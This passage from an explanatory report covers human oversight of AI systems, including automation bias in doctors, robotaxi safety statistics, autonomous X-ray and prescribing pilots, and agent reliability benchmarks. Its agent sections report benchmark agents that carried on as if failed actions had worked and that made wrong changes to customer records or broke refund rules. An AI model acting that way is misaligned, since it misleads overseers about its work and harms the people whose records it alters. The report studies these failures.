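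Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. The radiologists described earlier, who checked scans for bleeding inside the skull with an AI's help, met the first standard, with far fewer missed bleeds and false alarms than the AI alone. Colonoscopy can be tested only against the second, because the AI cannot carry out the procedure alone. Doctors using AI meet that standard on average. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. In the Norwegian trial, AI raised this share from 31.9% to 39.5% for less experienced doctors but did not help experienced ones.

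Doing better than both the AI alone and the human alone is harder. In the heart-sound experiment, physicians with AI did worse than the AI in the first block. In later blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than physicians without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well by itself. A later trial found a modest improvement.

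### Most experiments do not use rare errors

Supervising an AI that is wrong in a third of cases is very different from supervising one that is wrong in one case in 10,000.

| Study | How often the AI was wrong, or the target appeared | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Wrong in 12 of 40 test cases | Correct ratings after wrong advice |
| Schlicker and colleagues | Wrong in 10% to 100% of cases | Overall accuracy, and the catch rate in the last block |
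| *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* | Targets in as few as 10% of images | Missed targets, with no AI advice |
| Budzyń and colleagues; Pedersen and colleagues | Does not apply | Average detection of a common finding |

Rare errors are hard to study largely because reviewers must read so many cases. To see how reviewers handle 50 errors that occur once in 1,000 cases, researchers would need 50,000 cases. At a minute per case, that is more than 800 hours of reading. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) adds that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks, so they leave out much of what supervisors do at work.

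The catch rates in these experiments may therefore be too high or too low for an AI that rarely fails. The vigilance and prevalence results suggest that people would catch a smaller share of its errors, because they would expect so few. But they might catch a larger share of the severe ones, because several of the experiments used hard images, while a severe error at work, such as a proposal to delete a customer's database, may sometimes be obvious. The drop from 90% to 40% in the opening example is plausible, but no experiment has measured it.

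### Keeping the catch rate up

The simplest remedy is to tell people that the AI makes mistakes. The experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* suggest that this makes them less likely to adopt an AI's bias, though the participants were not medical experts and the medical task was simulated. Explaining the AI's reasons is less reliable. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase people's trust in a wrong recommendation.

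A more specific cue worked in a recent trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training each assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's average benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three models from different families. Their diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

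That is encouraging, but half of the recommendations were wrong, and the score covers all six cases, so it doesn't show how many of the errors were caught. The light also depends on the rating models detecting ChatGPT's errors. If they make the same mistake, the light will reassure the physician about a wrong recommendation.

Another common proposal is for the person to record a judgement before seeing the AI's. The face-matching paper cites preliminary evidence that this reduces reliance on wrong advice. Schlicker and colleagues tested it by making half of their physicians classify each heart sound first, and it did not help. In the last block, those physicians ended up with 52% correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The physicians who classified first also lost confidence in their first judgements over the experiment, even though those judgements had not become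 less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues cautiously suggest that these physicians doubted themselves instead of the AI.

Recording the doctor's judgement may still be useful if someone else resolves the conflict. A hospital could send every disagreement between doctor and AI to a second doctor, and the case would be reviewed even if the first doctor came to doubt their own judgement. But the first doctor would have to do the full job on every case, so the AI would save no work.

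Bainbridge suggested that operators preserve their skill by taking manual control for a short period in each shift, or by practising on a simulator if manual control is impractical. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she advised training general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses. The final irony she described was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most spending on training.

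Practice alone may not be enough to preserve skill. After the AI was introduced, doctors in the Polish study still did 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies without it, far more manual work than a short period in each shift would provide, but their unaided detection still fell. Practice might help more if someone told the doctors what they had missed.

A company can also change which cases people see. In the earlier escalation example, the agent decides four-fifths of the alerts itself and passes on the rest. It would get 2% of all alerts wrong, but 8% of those it passes on. An engineer who handles only those alerts sees difficult ones much more often, and can't defer to the agent's answer if the agent doesn't propose one. How much work this leaves for people varies between systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage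 points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Like any form of escalation, however, this does not help with silent failures.

Planting errors gets around their rarity more directly, and it also lets a company measure the catch rate. Agent A makes one severe error in 10,000 alerts, so its company could wait decades to learn how often its engineers catch such errors. Suppose the company instead plants one false proposal in every 200 alerts and blocks it from taking effect if an engineer approves it. After a year, the company has 50 results. If the engineers caught 40, the estimated catch rate for such errors is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 90%.

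Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a system's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. The company might avoid this by telling engineers that some errors are planted as tests, and revealing each one right after they decide. The measured catch rate would still describe engineers who see an error about once in 200 alerts, and they might do worse if the tests stopped. It would also cover only the mistakes that someone at the company had thought to plant.

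## What driverless cars and unreviewed medical AI have shown

When nobody reviews an AI system's decisions, its failure rate alone determines how often it harms people. Robotaxis have driven hundreds of millions of miles without such review, and US law requires their operators to report crashes. Medicine has less evidence, mainly from tests on stored X-rays and two prescription pilots in Utah.

### Waymo's crash rate

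Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It then expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and other cities. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers from 2021 to 2024 and found that the driverless cars' crash rate was 68% lower. In that time, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and people drove about 222 billion miles in the same cities. Both figures exclude freeways, which the driverless cars did not yet use.

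Waymo had 64 crashes that a person would probably or possibly have reported to the police, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The 95% confidence interval for this reduction is 60% to 75%. Waymo's rate of crashes with an injury was 81% lower than that of human drivers.

The result depends on the researchers' judgement. They read the company's account of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 372 driverless Waymo crashes in their sample, they answered yes for 25 and maybe for 39, and they counted both, which was the cautious choice. Waymo's crash rate would have been 88% below the human rate if they had counted only the 25, and 83% above it if they had counted all 372, although most of the 372 were bumps and scrapes that seldom appear in police records of human driving.

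The reduction varied widely between cities, but much less for injuries.

| City | Waymo crashes | Crash rate compared with people's | Injury crash rate compared with people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 76% lower | About 81% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 35% lower | About 75% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 71% lower | About 78% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3% higher | No injury crashes |

One likely reason is that police record minor crashes differently from place to place. In San Francisco, 53% of the recorded human crashes injured someone, compared with 29% in Phoenix. Drivers must report damage above $300 in Phoenix, but only above $1,000 in San Francisco. If San Francisco's records leave out more minor crashes, its human drivers look safer than they are. The injury column is less affected by this problem, but it is based on only 14 Waymo crashes.

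Austin's figure is very uncertain because it is based on only two crashes in about 560,000 miles. That count is compatible with anything from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. Figures for uncommon kinds of crash have the same problem. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, close to what human drivers would have had, but the true rate could have been less than half the human rate or more than three times it.

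### What is wrong with the federal crash reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. The agency wanted the reports mainly to find defects and order recalls, and they are hard to use for measuring safety. Teoh and his co-authors found that 1,692 reports described only 977 separate incidents. They removed about a quarter of these incidents because the car was not on a public road, a person was driving, or the event was not really a crash. Companies had redacted at least part of nearly every written account, and had redacted some entirely.

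The reports also do not distinguish between remote workers who advise the car and those who steer it. They omit mileage too, so IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo. Teoh and colleagues recommend compulsory monthly mileage figures for each location and mode of operation, standard codes for damage and injuries, and one clearly marked main record per crash. They think their method of reading every account is unsustainable as fleets grow.

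These gaps delay outside research. The study came out in July 2026 but covers crashes only to the end of 2024. By June 2026, Waymo had driven more than five times as far as in the study period, with newer software and in more places. IIHS president David Harkey said the present system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion. If an update made the cars more dangerous, the company might know within days, while outside researchers could take a year or more to show it.

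Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, shows how little a crash rate may matter after a severe failure. The IIHS researchers found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that people might have reported to the police, but they lacked the mileage data to calculate a rate. In 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit and then dragged the victim. Cruise stopped driverless operations that October, and even a very low crash rate would probably not have prevented this.

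### Waymo's own figures for 271 million miles

Waymo publishes its mileage and crashes on a safety page, along with files that let others repeat the calculations. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The page gives the number of crashes avoided and the percentage reduction, which together imply these totals:

| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
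|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82% |
| A serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |

The last row matters most here because a system could have few minor failures and still have too many severe ones. Waymo's reduction is larger for the worst crashes. Three is a small count, but its upper bound is about 7.8, which is 87% below the 58 expected for human drivers. Waymo uses police reports to decide whether an injury was serious and marks a case as unknown if it can't get one, so the count may rise. Ten more serious cases would still leave the total 78% below the human figure.

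With more mileage, Waymo could also answer the question about cyclists. It lists nine crashes that injured a cyclist, where it would expect 65 from human drivers. The biggest improvement was at junctions, with 15 injury crashes between vehicles instead of the expected 404. Rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below the expected number, at 88 instead of 169, and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. A car has fewer ways to avoid being hit from behind than to avoid a collision at a junction.

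Waymo chose the methods for this comparison, but the IIHS study offers a check on it. The two sources give very different crash rates but almost the same reduction, 82% from Waymo and 81% from the IIHS data. Waymo puts human drivers at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS study puts them at 1.49, partly because Waymo adds an estimate for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy streets where its taxis work. The rate for Waymo's cars is 0.67 on the company's page and 0.28 in the study. Some of the agreement is luck, because the city results differ. Waymo reports reductions of 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, while the IIHS data give about 75% and 78%. The conclusion that Waymo's cars injure people much less often than human drivers do looks secure, but the exact reduction in any one city looks uncertain.

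Neither analysis counts every kind of harm. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In one, an SUV entering a freeway hit a pickup truck while trying to get around a Waymo. The truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below, and two people in it complained of back pain.

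Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police data on human drivers leave out such vehicles too. That makes the counting fair, but a robotaxi that stops or crawls where a person would keep moving could cause crashes that never enter its record. If robotaxis cause such crashes more often than people do, the published 82% reduction is too large, though it would take a very large number of them to cancel it.

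### What the mileage can show about deaths

The law firm Reyes Law reviewed the federal files and found one fatal Waymo crash between June 2025 and July 2026, in Tempe, Arizona. An earlier one happened in San Francisco in January 2025 when, according to the website Humanoid Liability, a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles an hour hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo at a red light. The IIHS researchers found no fatal crashes before 2025, which brings the total to two in the 271.3 million miles.

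In the IIHS study's human benchmark, 4,895 drivers were involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national death rate in RAND's calculation, but the two are not comparable because RAND counted deaths on all roads, while the IIHS study counted every driver involved in a fatal crash on city roads other than freeways.

At the human rate, Waymo would have had about six fatal crashes. Two is better, but a driver no safer than a person would have a 6.3% chance of doing that well, which falls just short of 95% confidence. The upper bound gives the same answer:

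**6.30 ÷ 271.3 million = 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles**

The bound is just above the human rate of 2.2. Waymo likewise states on its page that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths. A small change in the benchmark could reverse the result, and the benchmark does not adjust for which streets Waymo uses or for changes since 2024.

With no further fatal crashes, the bound would drop below the human rate at about 286 million miles, which Waymo has probably passed by now. A third fatal crash would raise that distance to about 350 million miles. Reyes Law also mentions a crash in Dallas in August 2026, which may be the third. The answer would therefore depend on when the calculation is done.

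Leaving out crashes that were not the driver's fault would lower both the robotaxi rate and the human rate. In a page from around May 2026, Reyes Law found no fatal crash in which anyone had determined that a Waymo caused the death. Zero such crashes in 271.3 million miles gives an upper bound of 1.1 per 100 million miles. The human figure includes drivers whom somebody else hit. If half of the 4,895 drivers were blameless, the human rate would also be 1.1, and the comparison would remain a near tie.

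Other evidence makes a lower death rate likely. Serious injuries fell by 95%, and Waymo's cars have no human driver who might drink, speed or look at a phone. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because that test covers only the mistakes people make, it could not reveal a fatal mistake that only software would make.

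The total also combines miles from every software version since the service began, but passengers ride with the latest one. Waymo correctly says that dividing the miles between versions would weaken the statistics. If the latest version had driven 30 million miles without a fatal crash, the upper bound on its fatal crash rate would be 10 per 100 million miles, more than four times the human rate.

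### Tesla with and without a person in the car

Tesla has run robotaxis in both ways this report compares, with a human monitor and without one. It launched the service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car as a safety monitor, and began removing the monitors on January 22, 2026. It also sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which drives an owner's car while the owner watches the road.

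Tesla's October 2026 safety report covers 3.11 million miles driven with no employee on board. According to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026), nobody was injured, no airbags went off, and no pedestrian or cyclist was hit. Tesla estimates that over the same distance human drivers would have had 9.1 crashes that caused injuries, 4.1 that set off airbags and 0.52 that involved a pedestrian or cyclist.

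With no injuries in 3.11 million miles, the rule of three gives Tesla an upper bound of 0.96 injury crashes per million miles. That is well below Tesla's estimate of about 2.9 for human drivers, and below the 1.49 in the IIHS data. The record does not show that Tesla is as safe as Waymo, because a fleet with the injury rate on Waymo's page would have about a 12% chance of driving that far without an injury. The evidence on pedestrians and cyclists is weaker still, because an average human driver would have a 59% chance of hitting none over the same distance. For fatal crashes, the upper bound is 96 per 100 million miles, more than 40 times the human rate.

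The zero also depends on Tesla's definition, which counts an injury only if the robotaxi made first contact. Tesla Mag notes that this excludes a crash in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and the SUV's occupant went to hospital. Excluding that crash may be reasonable, but a human benchmark must then exclude similar crashes. If the crash is included, the upper bound rises to 1.5 per million miles, about the same as the IIHS rate for human drivers.

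Federal data make the robotaxis look less safe than the safety report does because they include minor crashes. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles up to mid-January, nearly all of them with monitors. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026) adds that two caused minor injuries. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), from Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, found 24 crashes after the monitors left.

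| | With a safety monitor | With no employee on board |
|---|---|---|
| Period | June 2025 to mid-January 2026 | January 22 to September 2026 |
| Miles | About 800,000 | Nearly 2 million |
| Reported crashes | 14 | 24 |
| Crashes per million miles | About 18 | About 12 |
| Crashes with an injury | 2 | 1 |

The table shows a better safety record without a monitor in the car, but the difference is small enough to be chance, and other changes made at the same time could also explain it. Tesla revised its software, moved into new cities, and chose where the cars could run without a monitor. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) reports that the median speed before the 43 robotaxi crashes in the federal file was 1 mile an hour, and that none happened on a highway.

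Tesla still uses human drivers for harder driving. It tests its Cybercab, a car designed as a robotaxi, with human drivers in places where it has no driverless permit. Four of these cars crashed in September 2026. One was travelling at 53 miles an hour on a highway in Philadelphia, and two of the other crashes injured someone. Tesla withheld the written accounts of all four. Supervised cars could therefore have worse crashes than driverless ones even if supervision prevents many accidents, because Tesla supervises its cars where accidents are more likely and more severe.

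A supervised car's crash rate depends on both the driver and the software. If the software would cause ten crashes per million miles and the driver prevents 90% of them, the car crashes once per million miles. Another car could have the same rate with software that would cause two crashes per million miles and a driver who prevents half of them. Without drivers, the first car would crash five times as often as the second. To predict the crash rate without drivers, Tesla would have to know how often drivers prevented a crash, which it cannot learn from crash reports.

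The federal file lists 950 crashes from January to September 2026 in which Tesla's driver-assistance systems were in use and an airbag went off, 536 of them on highways. Motorhead calculates that such crashes rose 160% on highways and 186% elsewhere from a year earlier, and argues that they grew faster than the miles driven. Tesla prefers to compare supervised driving with manual driving in its own cars, which it calls the most direct and statistically valid comparison. This keeps the type of car the same, but owners decide when to switch the system on. If they drive manually in heavy rain or at confusing junctions, manual driving will look more dangerous than it is.

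Even driverless cars have remote staff as backup. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote worker was driving a Tesla robotaxi, three of them after the monitors were gone. In four of the five, the car had already stopped or could not continue by itself. Handing control to a remote worker therefore led to three of the 24 driverless crashes. Tesla still reported its automated system as engaged each time. More than 2,700 reports from Waymo and its competitor Zoox include no crash with a remote worker driving, although Waymo's cars do request advice from remote staff.

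In December 2026, Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that the company did not make clear whether this includes supervised miles. Tesla's driverless counter stood at 3.64 million on October 25 and was rising by roughly half a million a week. At that rate, it would have reached about 6.5 million by the announcement, so the total probably includes supervised miles, unless the fleet grew very quickly. An upper bound on the failure rate calculated from the 10 million figure could therefore mix supervised and driverless miles, which most need to be kept separate.

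### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report healthy chest X-rays without a radiologist. It clears an X-ray only when it is highly confident that nothing is wrong, and leaves the rest to a radiologist. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested it on X-rays of 1,529 patients taken at four Danish hospitals in January 2020. Three chest specialists decided which X-rays were abnormal.

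ChestLink flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, or 99.1%, while the radiologists' original reports mentioned an abnormality in 72.3%. The gap was smaller for critical findings, where ChestLink caught 616 of 617 and the reports caught 93.5%. Some of the omissions may have been deliberate, because a radiologist writing for a busy doctor may leave out an old scar that doesn't affect treatment.

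ChestLink achieved this by being very cautious. It cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, so it would have saved radiologists about 8% of their reading. It also cleared ten abnormal X-rays, including one with a critical finding. About one in 13 of the 130 X-rays that no radiologist would have seen was therefore abnormal. This rate was high largely because 72% of the patients had an abnormal X-ray. If only 10% did and the AI performed in the same way, about 1 in 280 cleared X-rays would be abnormal. To judge the danger, a hospital needs to know both the AI's sensitivity and what share of its patients have abnormal X-rays.

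A second Danish study, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (Plesner and colleagues, 2024), measured how serious the misses were. The researchers modified a commercial AI so that they could adjust its caution. They first set it to miss the same number of X-rays as the radiologists' reports had, out of 1,231 with notable findings. A chest radiologist then graded the misses.

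| Severity of the missed finding | AI | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 158 | 158 |

The AI and the reports had identical accuracy on these X-rays, which hid a difference in critical findings. The AI missed almost twice as many, a difference that chance would be unlikely to produce. Once the AI was made cautious enough to catch at least 95.4% of notable X-rays, its critical misses were no more common than those in the reports. When set to catch 99%, it could still clear 47% of the unremarkable X-rays, and at 99.9%, about a quarter.

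Both studies used X-rays from 2020 and software that is now old, so today's systems may do better. Both were also tests rather than records of routine use. No patient went home because of the AI's decision, and the researchers had specialists reread every X-ray, which a hospital would not normally do. The true rate of critical misses could also be higher than the 2023 study found. It recorded one miss in 617 critical cases, which gives an upper bound of 0.77%, or about 1 in 130.

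### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has gone further and lets AI systems make some prescribing decisions for real patients. An AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs for chronic conditions. Doctors review the first 250 requests in each drug group and another 1,000 at the next stage.

A second pilot, run by Nolla Health, began on October 5, 2026. Its AI issues new prescriptions for acne from a short list of topical treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, a 2026 article in Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

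The rule of three gives the upper limit, at 95% confidence, on an AI's rate of dangerous decisions if it has made none by the end of each stage. The last column gives the chance that an AI that makes a dangerous decision in 1 of 1,000 cases would reach the end of that stage without making any.

| Stage completed without a dangerous decision | Cases so far | 95% upper bound | Chance that a 1 in 1,000 failure rate goes unseen |
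|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, first stage, per drug group | 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| Doctronic, second stage, per drug group | 1,250 | 0.24% | 29% |
| Nolla, first stage | 100 | 3% | 90% |
| Nolla, second stage | 500 | 0.6% | 61% |

These stages would expose an AI that often makes bad decisions, but they could easily miss one that makes a dangerous decision once in 1,000 cases. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a mistake can do. Most mistakes with an acne cream will cause a rash or fail to help, and the short list excludes more dangerous drugs, so an upper bound of 0.6% may be acceptable. The same bound would be alarming for a drug that can cause fatal bleeding or that a patient's failing kidneys can't clear. Doctronic's larger numbers therefore make sense. However, Doctronic uses the same number for every group, even though blood thinners are riskier than cholesterol tablets.

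Counting each drug group separately is sensible because an AI may handle one kind of drug well and another badly, but it leaves less evidence about each one. If ten groups each completed 1,250 requests without a dangerous decision, the combined upper bound on the average failure rate would be 0.024%. One group could still have a failure rate ten times the average if the other nine had no failures.

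The upper bounds also assume that the AI decided every case. If it passed 60% of a group's first 250 requests to a doctor, a clean record would cover only the 100 it completed by itself, and the bound would be 3% instead of 1.2%. For each drug group, a pilot should therefore report how many requests the AI received, how many it completed alone, how many of those completed decisions a doctor would have changed, and how much harm each of those could have done.

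A doctor who reviews the same record as the AI may approve the same mistake. If the patient forgot to mention a new medicine, the renewal will look correct from the record. Finding such failures requires checking later whether patients who received a renewal went to hospital or had to stop the drug. Like any random audit, the weekly sample in the final stage of Nolla's pilot will be slow to find rare errors.

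## Do more capable AI agents fail less often and less severely?

If each new model made far fewer rare errors than the last, checking for them would matter less. A company could upgrade its agent every few months and expect less danger, even from failures nobody had found. Software agents are the easiest systems to test for this improvement, because researchers can give an old model and a new one the same task as many times as they like.

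### Four kinds of reliability

An accuracy score hides severe failures, and it also doesn't show whether an agent would complete the same tasks tomorrow. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton measured reliability separately from accuracy, using four dimensions taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | Question | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Results, order of actions and cost over repeated runs |
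| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Accuracy with faults, new data formats or reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | Stated confidence compared with results |
| Safety | How much harm does it do? | How often it breaks a rule, and how serious the breach is |

For outcome consistency, let *s* be the share of an agent's runs on one task that succeed:

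**Outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2s − 1)²**

A task's consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. With five runs, four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while one that solves every task in three runs out of five scores 0.04. Both succeed 60% of the time, but a company could avoid giving the consistent agent the tasks it can't do.

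Discrimination, one of the measures of predictability, compares every success with every failure:

**Discrimination = pairs in which the success had the higher confidence ÷ all pairs**

Suppose an agent was 90%, 80% and 60% confident on three tasks that it completed, and 70% and 50% confident on two that it failed. Pairing each success with each failure gives six pairs. The success had the higher confidence in five of them, so the score is 0.83. Guessing would score 0.5. A low score means that the agent's confidence doesn't separate its successes from its failures well, which makes escalation unreliable.

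The safety score has the same structure as expected loss:

**Safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)**

A language model reads the record of each run, looks for breaches of the rules and grades them 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. If a run contains several breaches, only the worst one counts.

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, predictability and robustness into an overall score. They leave safety out and treat any worsening in it as a separate, hard constraint, because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely in 99% of tasks and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1% has a safety score of 0.99. If safety made up a quarter of the overall score, those catastrophes would lower it by only 0.0025.

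The score can mislead even when reported separately. An agent that commits a low-severity breach in 4% of tasks also scores 0.99, because the scale counts a high-severity breach as only four times as bad as a low-severity one. Agent A's severe errors, by contrast, cost 10,000 times as much as its ordinary ones. A company choosing between agents should put its own costs into the formula.

### Small gains over two years

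The Princeton group tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. They also attempted 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers and can issue refunds or change bookings. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers found errors in 24 of them.

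Each agent tried each task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also reworded every instruction five ways, changed the format of data and tools, and made tools and connections fail with a probability of 0.2. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. They turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' answers where they could, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

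Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, although the newer models were substantially more accurate. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Most coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but many had trouble when the same request was worded differently.

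Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones.

Most encouragingly, the newest leading models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, and most of the remaining breaches were of low or moderate severity. The most common breach was charging or refunding the wrong amount. High-severity breaches still occurred, though rarely.

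The consistency results make more capable models look worse than they are. An old model that never solves a task scores 1 for consistency on that task. A new model that solves it four times out of five scores 0.36, even though most companies would rather have the new one. This may partly explain why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that larger models can approach a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

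These tests have too few runs to measure a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Five runs of each of the 26 τ-bench tasks make 130 runs, which have a 1.3% chance of including such a rare failure. Adding the 825 runs on GAIA raises the chance to about 9%. For an agent with no violations in its 130 τ-bench runs, the upper bound on the violation rate would be 2.3% if the runs were independent. They aren't, because the five runs of each task repeat the same situation, and counting only the 26 tasks raises the bound to about 11%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 cases without a failure, by the rule of three, or a forecast like that of Jones and colleagues.

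### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect capability would solve the problem, since a model that was always right would also be perfectly consistent, but they point out that today's agents are far from perfect. For imperfect agents, a great deal depends on whether they have to succeed once or every time.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, a 2026 paper on the statistics of such tests, gives the formula for succeeding at least once. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* calls this measure pass@k. If an agent has probability *p* of completing a task and its *k* attempts are independent:

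**Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

**Chance of success every time = pᵏ**

| Success rate per attempt | At least once in 5 | All 5 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59% | 12% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.9% | Almost 100% | 99.5% | 98% |

A programmer can test five patches and keep the one that works, but an agent that changes customers' bookings needs to get it right the first time, because each wrong attempt may alter a real record. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes repeated runs in which agents completed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time. A company that tried each task once might have counted any of the 24 as solved.

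### Newer models that repeat their successes

Tests of late-2026 models are more encouraging than the Princeton study. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, banking support and office support, and ran each task 20 times. A simulated customer or employee asks for something, such as a refund, and reveals further facts only if the agent asks. A program then checks the company's records, and the agent passes only if it has made every required change and no others.

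The last column below is each model's failure rate multiplied by the share of its failures in which it changed the records wrongly, for example by updating the wrong customer.

| Model | Average success per run | Tasks completed in all 20 runs | Runs ending in a wrong change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 0.8% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 3.5% |
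| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 1.0% |

Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its runs and completed nearly half the tasks in all 20 runs. With the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would have done so on only about 0.03% of them, so its failures must be concentrated in the rest, where it succeeded about 36% of the time. A company could find those tasks by testing and give them to people. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average success rate, but Astra completed more than two and a half times as many tasks every time. OpenAI's older o3-pro succeeded in only 19.3% of its runs, so it can have completed no more than 19.3% of tasks every time, less than half of Astra's share. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that reliability has stopped improving.

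Newer models tended to make fewer wrong changes, which is the best evidence in these tests that they do less damage. The older o3-pro made a wrong change in about 22% of its runs, nearly 30 times the rate of its successor Astra. The trend is uneven, though. GPT-5.4 had almost the same average success as Claude Opus 5 but made about four times as many wrong changes, and Qwen3.8-27B made fewer wrong changes than several stronger models did.

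Some harmful runs may also be missing from that column. Li and colleagues gave each failed run a single label, and the largest category, trouble with tools, includes runs in which the agent carried on as if a failed action had worked. Even a rate of 0.7% would mean 70 wrong changes in 10,000 tasks. The test is large, with 10,140 runs per model, but it would have only a 64% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

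Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) also found in *APIFlow-Bench* that stronger models repeat their successes more consistently. They work for Postman, which sells tools for building APIs, the interfaces through which programs send each other instructions. They ran 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks. Each model solved between 85% and 92% of the tasks at least once, but the share solved all five times ranged from 42% to 86%. For leading models, that share was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below the share solved in an average run, while for two small models it was 14.6 and 26.3 points below.

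This seems to contradict the Princeton finding that small models are often just as consistent. The difference is partly in the scoring, since the Princeton measure counts an agent that always fails as consistent, while Wan and colleagues count only successes.

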